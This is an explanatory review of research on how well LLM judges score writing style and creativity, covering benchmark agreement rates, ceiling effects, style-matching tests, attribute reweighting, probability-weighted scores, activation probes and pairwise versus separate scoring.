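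The resulting collection, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. But the lengths are only loosely matched. In English, the standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the two texts in each pair were nearly equal in length.

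Fourteen LLM judges, given no examples, chose the better of two texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. On average, they agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The judges' usual strictness on grammar probably doesn't explain the low agreement, because the filter had removed texts with serious mistakes.

Some judges scored well above or below chance, although Ying and colleagues describe this average as no better than chance. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would almost always land within 3 points of 50%. Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 agreed with them on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, which is also too far from 50% to be guesswork. A judge that scores well below 50% may have detected a difference between the texts and preferred the one the annotators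 rejected, although unreadable answers that counted as wrong would have the same effect.

The results also vary widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poems but only 34.8% of English scripts. Ying and colleagues take this variation as a sign that judges rely on habits specific to each genre. But nearly all the percentages for English scripts are multiples of 1/23, and nearly all those for Chinese poems are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that there were only 23 and 11 pairs. The lowest figure the paper highlights, 18.2% on Chinese poems, would then be two correct choices out of 11. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on English scripts, which may reflect a real weakness, but they were all tested on the same few pairs.

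### The reward model that reached 81.8%

The same experiment included seven reward models. Four return a score directly and averaged 52.7%. The other three write out their reasoning first. Ying and colleagues report that models of this kind reach 81.8%, but that figure is a single model's result in English.

| Reward model that reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
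| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The six results average 64.6%. Reasoning alone can't explain the best result, because the model in the bottom row also reasons first, has the same number of parameters and does little better than guessing. Among the 14 LLM judges, those built for reasoning had no clear advantage either.

The table of reward models also seems to contain an error. In English, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same average, standard deviation and accuracy in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, they differ by one point, 48.0% against 49.0%. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. That makes the 52.7% average uncertain, but it doesn't affect the LLM judges' results.

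### Newer judges on the same pairs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested newer judges on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench included in LongJudgeBench. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The sample contains 526 comparisons, which fits 263 pairs shown twice. Agreement with the annotators averaged 57.8%. The same judges averaged 81.7% when they only had to check a solution's correctness against a reference answer.

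Some of the poor result comes from judges that choose by position. If a judge picks whichever text comes first, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half right. The last column of the table excludes those pairs and shows how often the judge agreed with the annotators on the rest, assuming the judge never declared a tie.

| Judge | Agreement | Choice changed with the order | Agreement on the other pairs |
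|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall results for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice depended on the order of presentation for most pairs. It made the same choice in both orders for about 100 pairs, probably the easier ones, and agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. Kimi nearly always made the same choice in both orders, but disagreed with the annotators on 43% of those pairs. More runs or a better order of presentation would help DeepSeek but not Kimi, whose stable preferences differ from the annotators'.

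Giving the judges a rubric raised the average by only 0.2 points. GPT-5.2 improved by 4.6 points, and no other judge changed by more than 1.3. With so few pairs, even GPT-5.2's gain could be due to chance.

### Stories that all get full marks

A judge that scores one text at a time may fail to distinguish between texts at all. In August 2026, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared human and LLM scores of 200 short stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. People had written 100 of the stories for a Reddit forum, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written 20 each. Neither the human raters nor the judge was told which stories came from people and which from models. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 11 qualities from 1 to 5, each in a separate prompt to limit the halo effect.

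| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, while people gave the same stories an average of 3.27. It also gave all 100 AI stories full marks on five other qualities, including originality and literary value. Because of this ceiling effect, the scores on these qualities can't be used to rank the five models or their stories.

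Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased toward AI stories. The creativity scores alone are weak evidence for that, because the judge scored AI stories 0.10 points above human ones and people scored them 0.11 above. The human stories already averaged 4.90, so there was almost no room for a larger difference. The bias is easier to see on qualities where the scale had room left. The judge scored AI stories 0.70 points higher than human ones on novelty and 0.57 higher on fluency, while people scored them 0.15 and 0.19 higher. The judge favored AI stories more than people did on nine of the 11 qualities.

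The judge's ranking of the human-written stories agreed only weakly with people's rankings. The Kendall correlation was highest for elaboration (detail and development), at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so a high surprise score from this judge gives almost no information about whether a reader would be surprised.

The human scores are noisy, which lowers all these correlations. The 115 volunteers gave 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story. Nine in ten were native Italian speakers, and they could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so some readers may have rated the style of a translation. But noise explains the gap between surprise and elaboration only if people disagree far more about surprise. The experiment also used only one judge, which newer models now outperform.

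The judge's creativity scores also seem to reflect different qualities from the human raters' scores. People's overall creativity scores correlated most with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's correlated most with elaboration and not at all with surprise. Since the judge gave nearly every story a 5 for creativity, its correlations depend on the few stories that scored lower.

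### Where experts put human drafts first

Experts and LLM judges can disagree even more sharply about professional writing. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew, making about 3,000 judgments. They chose the better review on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. These criteria cover much more than style, but structure and usefulness depend on many of the same choices about how to present material.

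The experts ranked human drafts first on all five criteria. AI drafts beat human drafts on overall usefulness in only 23.0% of direct comparisons with a clear winner. A Qwen3-235B judge then compared 500 of the same pairs and ranked human drafts eighth out of ten. Zhao and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means a more certain win. A human draft should beat a GPT-5.2 draft about 78% of the time under the experts' ratings, but almost never under the judge's.

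The two rankings differ almost entirely in where they place the human drafts. Zhao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.467 between them for overall usefulness. Calculating it from the two published leaderboards gives 0.64, perhaps because the experts' ranking was slightly different on the 500 pairs. Without the human drafts, the correlation between the leaderboards rises to 0.97. The judge ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, but it ranked the human drafts, which the experts liked best, below seven of those systems.

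Testing a judge only on AI-written texts can miss this reversal, because Qwen3-235B would have passed that test easily. Stronger judges did better on the full set, so the reversal is not typical of every judge. With the same plain prompt, the correlation with the experts' ranking for overall usefulness was 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Early tests of style matching

Tests of style matching began with style transfer, where a program rewrites a sentence to change its style, such as making it more formal or polite, without changing its content. Researchers usually rate how far the style has shifted, how well the content has survived and how fluent the sentence is. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) reports that in studies from 2023 and 2024, LLM judges agreed with people about content only as well as older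 programs that measure the similarity of two sentences did. This is a weak result, because similarity programs can't tell a change of style from a change of meaning.

Pauli and colleagues suspected that the test data made the older programs look good. In most of the collections they examined, sentences that people rated highly on one quality also scored well on the others. The correlation between human ratings of style and fluency ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 in the four collections that had both. A judge that scored only fluency would therefore seem to measure style.

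One study built 500 examples to break the link between changing the style more and losing more of the meaning. The rewrites that changed the style most kept the meaning, while the more cautious ones contained a deliberate error. On these examples, many similarity measures had no correlation with human ratings of content. The early correlations reported for style transfer are now mainly of historical interest, because judges have improved and because the early data allowed a method to do well for the wrong reason.

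### Which text sounds like this author?

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested style matching with longer texts. Each of the 636 items had a sample by one author and two candidate texts, and the judge had to pick the one closer in style to the sample. The samples came from eight kinds of writing, including emails, news reports, song lyrics and short stories.

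The experiment had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, one candidate was by the same author and the other was by a different author in a different kind of writing, such as a lyric instead of an email. At the middle level, both candidates were the same kind of writing. At the hardest level, a language model wrote both candidates for the same request, but it saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

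| Method | Different kind of writing | Different author | Written with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 67.9% | 60.1% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |

StyleDistance is a model trained to place texts in similar styles close together, and BLEU is an older measure of word overlap. GPT-4.1 was clearly the best method on the first two versions, but its lead over BLEU on the third could be chance. The third version is the closest to practical use, where someone wants to know whether a model's email sounds like them.

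The 67.8% may still understate the judge's ability. The answer key records which text the model wrote after seeing a sample, not which one people find more similar. If the model failed to pick up the author's style, both candidates would be equally far from it, and no judge could reliably pick the one marked correct. Jangra and colleagues checked the generated texts by hand and found that they often lacked features such as unusual capitalization and niche slang.

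The answer format also matters for weak judges. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 15.7% of the time on the easiest version, far worse than guessing, because the prompt allowed it to answer "both" or "none". When researchers removed those options, its accuracy on nearly the same items rose to 52.6%, which is still no better than chance at telling the styles apart.

### Matching the author or the training texts

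The choice of sample can also distort a score for style matching. In *SeenRef* (November 2026), Jung and An trained small add-ons to a language model, each on up to eight comments by one Korean Wikipedia user. The trained model then wrote a comment from a list of points taken from another of that user's comments. For comparison, a model trained on a different user wrote a comment from the same points.

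LLM judges picked which of two outputs was closer to a user's style. They chose the output of the model trained on that user 75.4% of the time when they saw texts from the model's training, but only 63.4% of the time when they saw other texts by the same user. Guessing would give 50%, so the advantage over guessing fell by nearly half. The test had 147 items and no human raters, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

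To measure the effect more precisely, Jung and An scored the user's original comment as well as the model's output:

inflation = [score of output − score of original, with training texts] − [score of output − score of original, with unseen texts]

Subtracting the original's score from the output's removes any shift that affects every text when the sample changes. With a scoring model that Jung and An had trained, the output scored 0.32 below the original on training texts and 0.70 below it on unseen ones, an inflation of 0.38. The effect also appeared when Claude Opus 5.5 did the scoring.

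The evidence doesn't support the obvious explanation, that the model copies its training texts. One version of the model reproduced long passages of its training texts in 95.5% of cases when it received the matching points, and another did so in only 1.7%, yet both had the same inflation. Whatever the cause, the remedy is to show the judge several of the author's texts that the model wasn't trained on. Jung and An found no clear inflation for models trained on 32 texts instead of eight, so the problem may be limited to small training sets.

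A separate part of the experiment tested how well new judges recognize a writer. Several models read pairs of Korean comments and rated their confidence that one person had written both. Most of the pairs by different people came from the same discussion page, so the topic was less helpful as a clue. The probability that a pair by one author scored higher than a pair by two was 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.73 for the best of twelve older methods, and 0.50 for guessing. The comments are public, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training.

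Gemini 4 Argon scored only 0.46 on the same test, apparently because when it answered "no", it gave its confidence in the "no" instead of the probability that the authors were the same. After Jung and An reversed those scores, its result rose to 0.92. A judge can therefore recognize a style well and still return useless numbers if the prompt doesn't specify what they mean.

### Why one number fits style badly

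Style combines qualities that often conflict. For example, a plain essay might deserve a 5 for clarity and a 2 for vividness, and an ornate one the reverse. An editor who gives clarity 70% of the weight scores the plain essay 4.1 and the ornate one 2.9. An editor who gives vividness 70% reverses those scores, and equal weights give both essays 3.5. The two editors agree on how clear and vivid each essay is, but no single score for an essay can represent both of their opinions.

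In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges disagree in this way. They separated perceiving (deciding which of two responses has more of some attribute) from weighting (deciding how much each attribute matters). Twenty-one judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, level of detail and humor. Each attribute had its own prompt, which the judges answered twice, once with the responses in each order.

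Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 picked one plan as more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently picked the other as more insightful.

The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement between judges. It leaves out two judges whose attribute choices depended heavily on presentation order; with them included, agreement falls to 83.6%. It also counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same clear answer in both orders, which removes many of the cases that are hardest to perceive. Agreement was much lower on some attributes that strongly influence the choice of winner, such as factual accuracy (64.2%), so judges do perceive some things differently.

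However, different perceptions can't explain all the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also looked at cases where two judges gave clear answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

### Changing the weights

To estimate how much each attribute matters to a judge, Cao and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts a choice from a weighted sum:

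P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, for example +1 for A and −1 for B. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a general leaning toward A or B. Suppose A is more vivid, B is more concise, and nothing else differs. If a judge's weights are 0.8 for vividness and 0.5 for conciseness, the sum is 0.3 and the judge prefers A with a probability of 57%. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.9, the sum is −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%.

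The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Fitting them separately on two halves of the data gave nearly the same weights, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The formula predicts what a judge chooses but doesn't show that the judge adds up attributes in this way.

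If a judge identifies the attributes of texts well but weights them badly, replacing the weights should help. Reweighting does this without changing the judge. The judge first answers the attribute questions for each pair of texts. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices the judge should match, whether those come from people or another source. For new pairs, those weights turn the judge's attribute answers into a choice.

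Reweighting raised average agreement with the reference choices from 66.48% to 71.97% on pairs the regression had not seen, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one collection with unusually obvious differences in style. Without it, the gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49.

Reweighting is most useful when there are few reference choices to learn from. With 256 per collection, it beat fine-tuning, which retrains the judge itself, for all four judges compared. With all the training data, fine-tuning was better for three of the four. For three judges, reweighting also beat a rubric that named the six most important attributes but left the judge to decide how much each one counts. For the fourth, the two methods were about equal.

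The main drawback is the number of calls, since asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 for each pair. Using only the six most important attributes cut this to 12 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points across the four judges, but choosing those six first required the answers for all 87.

The weights also have to suit the task. Longer responses tended to win in one collection and lose in another, so weights from the first would hurt in the second. The collections consist mainly of chatbot answers, summaries and tests with checkable answers. Cao and colleagues did not use WritingPreferenceBench or any other collection devoted to creative writing, so how much reweighting would help with creative writing is unknown.

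### How far people's disagreement limits a judge

People disagree about style too, so no judge can agree with all of them. In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, human raters agreed 77.9% of the time about content and 64.1% of the time about style. They agreed only 40.0% of the time about how useful a text would be as a draft to edit.

If each rater had to choose one of two texts, the 64.1% agreement between raters gives a rough limit on how often any judge can agree with one person. Suppose every pair is equally hard and each person picks the more popular text with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.641 when p is about 0.77, so a judge that always picked the more popular text would agree with one person about 77% of the time. If people instead agree completely on some pairs and guess on the rest, the limit is only 64%. The real limit for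 this task is probably between the two.

A judge that agrees with one person's taste 65% of the time may therefore be close to the best possible result, but this depends on the question. In the literature reviews, pairs of experts agreed about structure 63.9% of the time, and the Qwen judge agreed with experts 59.8% of the time. On overall usefulness, experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The expert and judge figures aren't fully comparable, because the judge got half credit whenever an expert had no preference. Still, disagreement between people could explain most of the judge's errors on structure but very few of those on usefulness.

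The limit that label noise puts on accuracy is harder to estimate for WritingPreferenceBench. Some of its labels are probably noise, because only two of three annotators had to prefer the same text, and three people choosing at random would always meet that requirement if none declared a tie. But one reward model matched 81.8% of the English labels, so if that result is correct, the limit can't be much lower. The LLM judges averaged about 55% in English, and label noise can't account for the difference.

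Style scores can also be good when the people who set the standard agree on it. On a Polish legal exam, LLM judges' style scores were close to the examiners', perhaps because legal writing has firm conventions.

### Three possible causes

LLM judges may score style inaccurately because they fail to detect some qualities, because they detect them but give more weight to other criteria, or because they favor prose similar to their own. The evidence supports different explanations for different failures.

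The strongest judges can probably perceive style in general. Claude Opus 5.5 could hardly have identified who wrote short comments so well without noticing how each person writes. Smaller judges such as Llama 3.1 8B seem to lack this ability. Judges may also fail to perceive qualities that depend on a whole text. Recognizing surprise in a story requires a sense of what a reader expects at each point. The near-zero correlation in the story experiment is consistent with a judge that lacks this sense, although the judge's high scores left little variation to measure.

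Different priorities explain more of the results on creative writing. Kimi-K2.6 made the same choices when the order changed but still often disagreed with the annotators, and o3 agreed with them less often than chance. The literature reviews provide further evidence. Zhao and colleagues added expert-judged pairs on similar topics and examples of good research suggestions to the Qwen judge's prompt. The correlation between its ranking and the experts' for overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.634. The examples didn't make the model more capable, so it must already have been able to detect much of what the experts valued.

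The evidence that judges prefer model-like prose is clearest when they score human texts against AI texts. In the literature reviews, the Qwen judge ranked the AI systems in the same order as the experts did and disagreed only about where the human writers belonged. Zhao and colleagues also found that two judges agreed with each other 74–78% of the time, even on criteria where they often disagreed with the experts, which suggests a shared taste. In the story experiment, Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable each text was to a language model. The judge tended to give the more predictable stories higher scores for novelty and originality, although those words mean nearly the opposite of predictability.

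This preference can't be the only cause, because models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench and the judges still did poorly. They may favor whichever of two AI texts is more typical of a model, but neither benchmark tested that. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test whether the judge disliked the human drafts for their prose, their formatting or some other difference from what the AI drafts had in common. A direct test would be to have a model rewrite the human drafts in its own style, keeping their content and structure, and then repeat the comparison. If the rewritten drafts rose from eighth place to near the top, the prose would be the cause.

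## Getting a finer score from the same judge

An LLM judge can give two texts the same score even when it detects a difference between them. That difference may still appear in the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score or in its internal calculations, and researchers have tried several ways to recover it without retraining the judge.

### Averaging the possible scores

The simplest method is the average described earlier, in which each possible score is weighted by its probability:

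weighted score = Σ s × p(s)

The sum runs over every score s on the scale. Some probability may fall on tokens that aren't scores, so it is common to divide each p(s) by the total probability of the permitted scores, which makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

If a judge gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for essay A and 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 for essay B, it prints a 4 for both. The probability-weighted score is 0.30 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.8 for essay A and 4.3 for essay B.

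The average still doesn't show how certain the judge is. A judge certain of a 4 and a judge split evenly between a 3 and a 5 both produce 4.0.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean orders texts better than the most likely score. The four judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They assessed pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench, two datasets that record which answer people preferred. Across several prompt formats, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives results for two of the judges when they scored one answer at a time from 1 to 9, with a tie counted as half right.

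| Judge and collection | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean was right 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. An extra 22 points on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points overall, close to the actual gain of 4.0.

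Lengthening the scale from nine points to 99 did not help. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%.

Weighted scores lose some of their advantage when the judge explains its reasons before scoring, because it then puts nearly all the probability on one number. On RewardBench, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities was 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama's mean scores from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues tried just one style of explanation per format, and their judges predate most models that reason at length before answering, so it is unclear whether skipping the reasoning would help a current judge.

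### Weighted scores, "yes" and probes

Ties are common partly because judges that score answers one at a time give most of them high scores. In Girrbach and colleagues' experiment with 12 judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

In 50.1% of pairs, Llama 3 70B gave a higher score on the 1–5 scale to the answer that GPT-4 preferred. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 92.6%. The judge therefore tied 42.5% of the pairs and put only 7.4% in the wrong order, so ties were its main problem.

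Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with two other remedies. One asks the judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which applies the same idea to checking a model's reasoning, defines it as:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Each P is the total probability of all the tokens that express that verdict. If the judge printed only "yes" or "no", there would be just two score levels and many scores would tie.

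The other remedy is a probe, a small model trained to estimate quality from the judge's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on pairs of better and worse answers.

The table shows how often each method put a pair in the right order, averaged over ten collections. Ties between printed scores were broken at random.

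| Judge | Printed, 1–10 | Weighted | "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighted scores were best for the top three judges and failed for the other two. Prometheus didn't follow the prompts for weighted scores or "yes", so it rarely returned anything usable. Qwen3 14B returned probabilities, but they were a poor guide to quality. When it ranked 22 answers to the same request, its weighted scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its printed scores. On the same test, weighted scores raised Llama's correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. The reference ranking came from GPT-5-Mini, so the test measures agreement with another model.

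The probability of "yes" is better for ranking answers than for measuring their quality, because most values lie close to 0 or 1. For the first four judges in the table, its average correlation with 1–5 ratings from people and GPT-4 was 0.46 to 0.53, compared with 0.53 to 0.63 for their printed scores. Probes worked with every judge that had one, including Prometheus, but their correlations with the ratings were also low, at 0.39 to 0.48. They were trained to separate better answers from worse ones, which probably pushes their scores toward the extremes.

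Even where weighted scores worked, they matched these ratings no better than the printed scores did (for Llama, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.61). The extra detail mainly helps to rank answers that would otherwise tie. Girrbach and colleagues point out that finer scores can be stretched or shifted without changing the ranking, but deciding how far to stretch them requires human-scored texts.

Using a printed score alongside a weighted one can still improve on the weighted score alone. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for aggregating judges' scores, the average Spearman correlation was 0.263 with printed scores alone, 0.310 with weighted scores alone, and 0.367 with both.

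### Probes on 1,600 news summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested probes against human experts. Versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters scored the 1,600 summaries in the SummEval collection for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt and a 1–5 scale for each.

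The researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it would write the score. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries experts had rated highly, or on those they had rated poorly. This left 42 to 87 features per quality.

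For each quality, a probe was trained on 1,280 summaries to predict the median of three expert ratings, then tested on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The middle column is for a control trained on the same expert ratings, but with only the judge's five score probabilities as input.

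| Judge and quality | Judge's score | Probabilities refitted to experts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3: consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Gemma 3: fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 3: relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 3.5: coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Qwen 3.5: consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Qwen 3.5: fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
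| Qwen 3.5: relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did in seven of eight cases. The exception was Gemma's consistency score, where agreement fell from 0.639 to 0.557. Both gains on relevance are small enough to be due to chance. The autoencoder made little difference, since a probe that used all of Gemma's activations reached 0.679 on coherence and 0.581 on fluency.

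### What the probes had that the judges did not

The comparison favors the probes, because they learned from expert ratings and the judges had seen none. On fluency, refitting the probabilities accounts for about four fifths of Gemma's rise from −0.419 to 0.558, so most of that improvement comes from learning how generously the experts scored. On coherence, refitting barely helped, and the probe still scored 0.17 higher than the refitted probabilities. The coherence result is therefore better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the score.

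Haldar and colleagues also put the judges at a disadvantage by rounding each summary's weighted score to a whole number, which discards the detail that weighting recovers. In the GPT-4o test on RewardBench, rounding the mean to the nearest of nine scores lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2%.

Gemma's unrounded fluency scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the experts' ratings. Gemma tended to score more fluent summaries higher, but its scores were far too low. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the experts' score for only 13%.

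The rubric may have caused much of this. It told the judges to look for capitalization errors and formatting problems, and the summaries in SummEval are entirely in lower case. A judge that applied the rubric literally would mark down almost every summary, while the experts evidently overlooked the lower case. The crowdworkers' fluency ratings also disagreed with the experts' (−0.39), so the failure isn't unique to LLM judges.

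A probe could also score well by recognizing which system wrote a summary and predicting that system's usual rating, because the same articles and systems appeared in both the training and test data. SummEval contains 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, one from each of 16 summarization systems, and differences between systems explain up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings. A control that used 13 simple properties of the text, such as length and repeated phrases, reached an alpha of only 0.138 at best, which makes this shortcut less likely. Leaving whole systems out of the training data would test for it directly.

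Haldar and colleagues recommend probes for diagnosing a judge, not for replacing its score. That seems right, since anyone with 1,280 expert ratings could also use those ratings to correct the judge's scores.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, give another reason for caution. They trained probes on 50 judges using LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the more attractive answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with people on 45.6% of pairs and the probes on 84.6%, but always choosing the shorter answer would have agreed with people on 79.9%. After they removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes agreed with people on 68.6% of pairs, still well above the judges.

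When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes no longer did better than the printed scores on two collections in Indian languages. Each collection had only 80 scored items, so the tests could have missed a modest gain. They argue that a probe helps when the judge has the right information but goes wrong in producing its answer. If so, a probe can't help when the judge never detected the quality being scored.

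Results for probes also vary widely between experiments. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult answer pairs, Girrbach and colleagues' Qwen3 14B probes were right on about 90% of pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged about 54%, even though they were trained on JudgeBench itself. Many of Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges were weak, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to be a reason to test a probe on the texts it will score.

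### Asking which text is better

Pairwise comparison is another way to break ties, and it works with any model. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 assess 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, first with a separate score from 0 to 100 for each answer and then by direct comparison. He measured the benefit as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

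recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Quality here means the average reference score of the chosen answers. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score when scoring them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell many of them apart.

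The gain didn't carry over to a stricter test with four answers per request. When Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens each method used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Four answers need four scores but six comparisons, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

A better judge may help more than a different format. GPT-5.2 reached 69.4% recovery when it scored four answers separately on a sample of 500 requests, while GPT-5 reached 21.0% on the full set of 5,000.

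Comparison can also make a judge more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the judge's less-preferred answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. In another test, both answers followed the instructions equally well and differed only in these features. Separate scores correctly tied on 85–93% of those pairs, but pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2–7%.

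Coarse scores have an advantage here, because a small irrelevant change often doesn't move them. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the task. An assertive tone doesn't affect whether an answer follows instructions, but it may matter a lot to someone judging style.

The choice of format therefore depends on the texts, and *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found the same. On ordinary answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with people on 52.3% of pairs when it scored answers separately and 69.4% when it compared them. On the deceptive pairs in LLMBar, comparison lowered its accuracy slightly, from 87.8% to 85.9%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further, from 52.4% to 36.1%.

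For the separate scores in that experiment, Jeong and colleagues used printed whole numbers on MT-Bench but weighted scores on LLMBar. Some of the pairwise advantage on MT-Bench may therefore just reflect ties that weighting would have broken.

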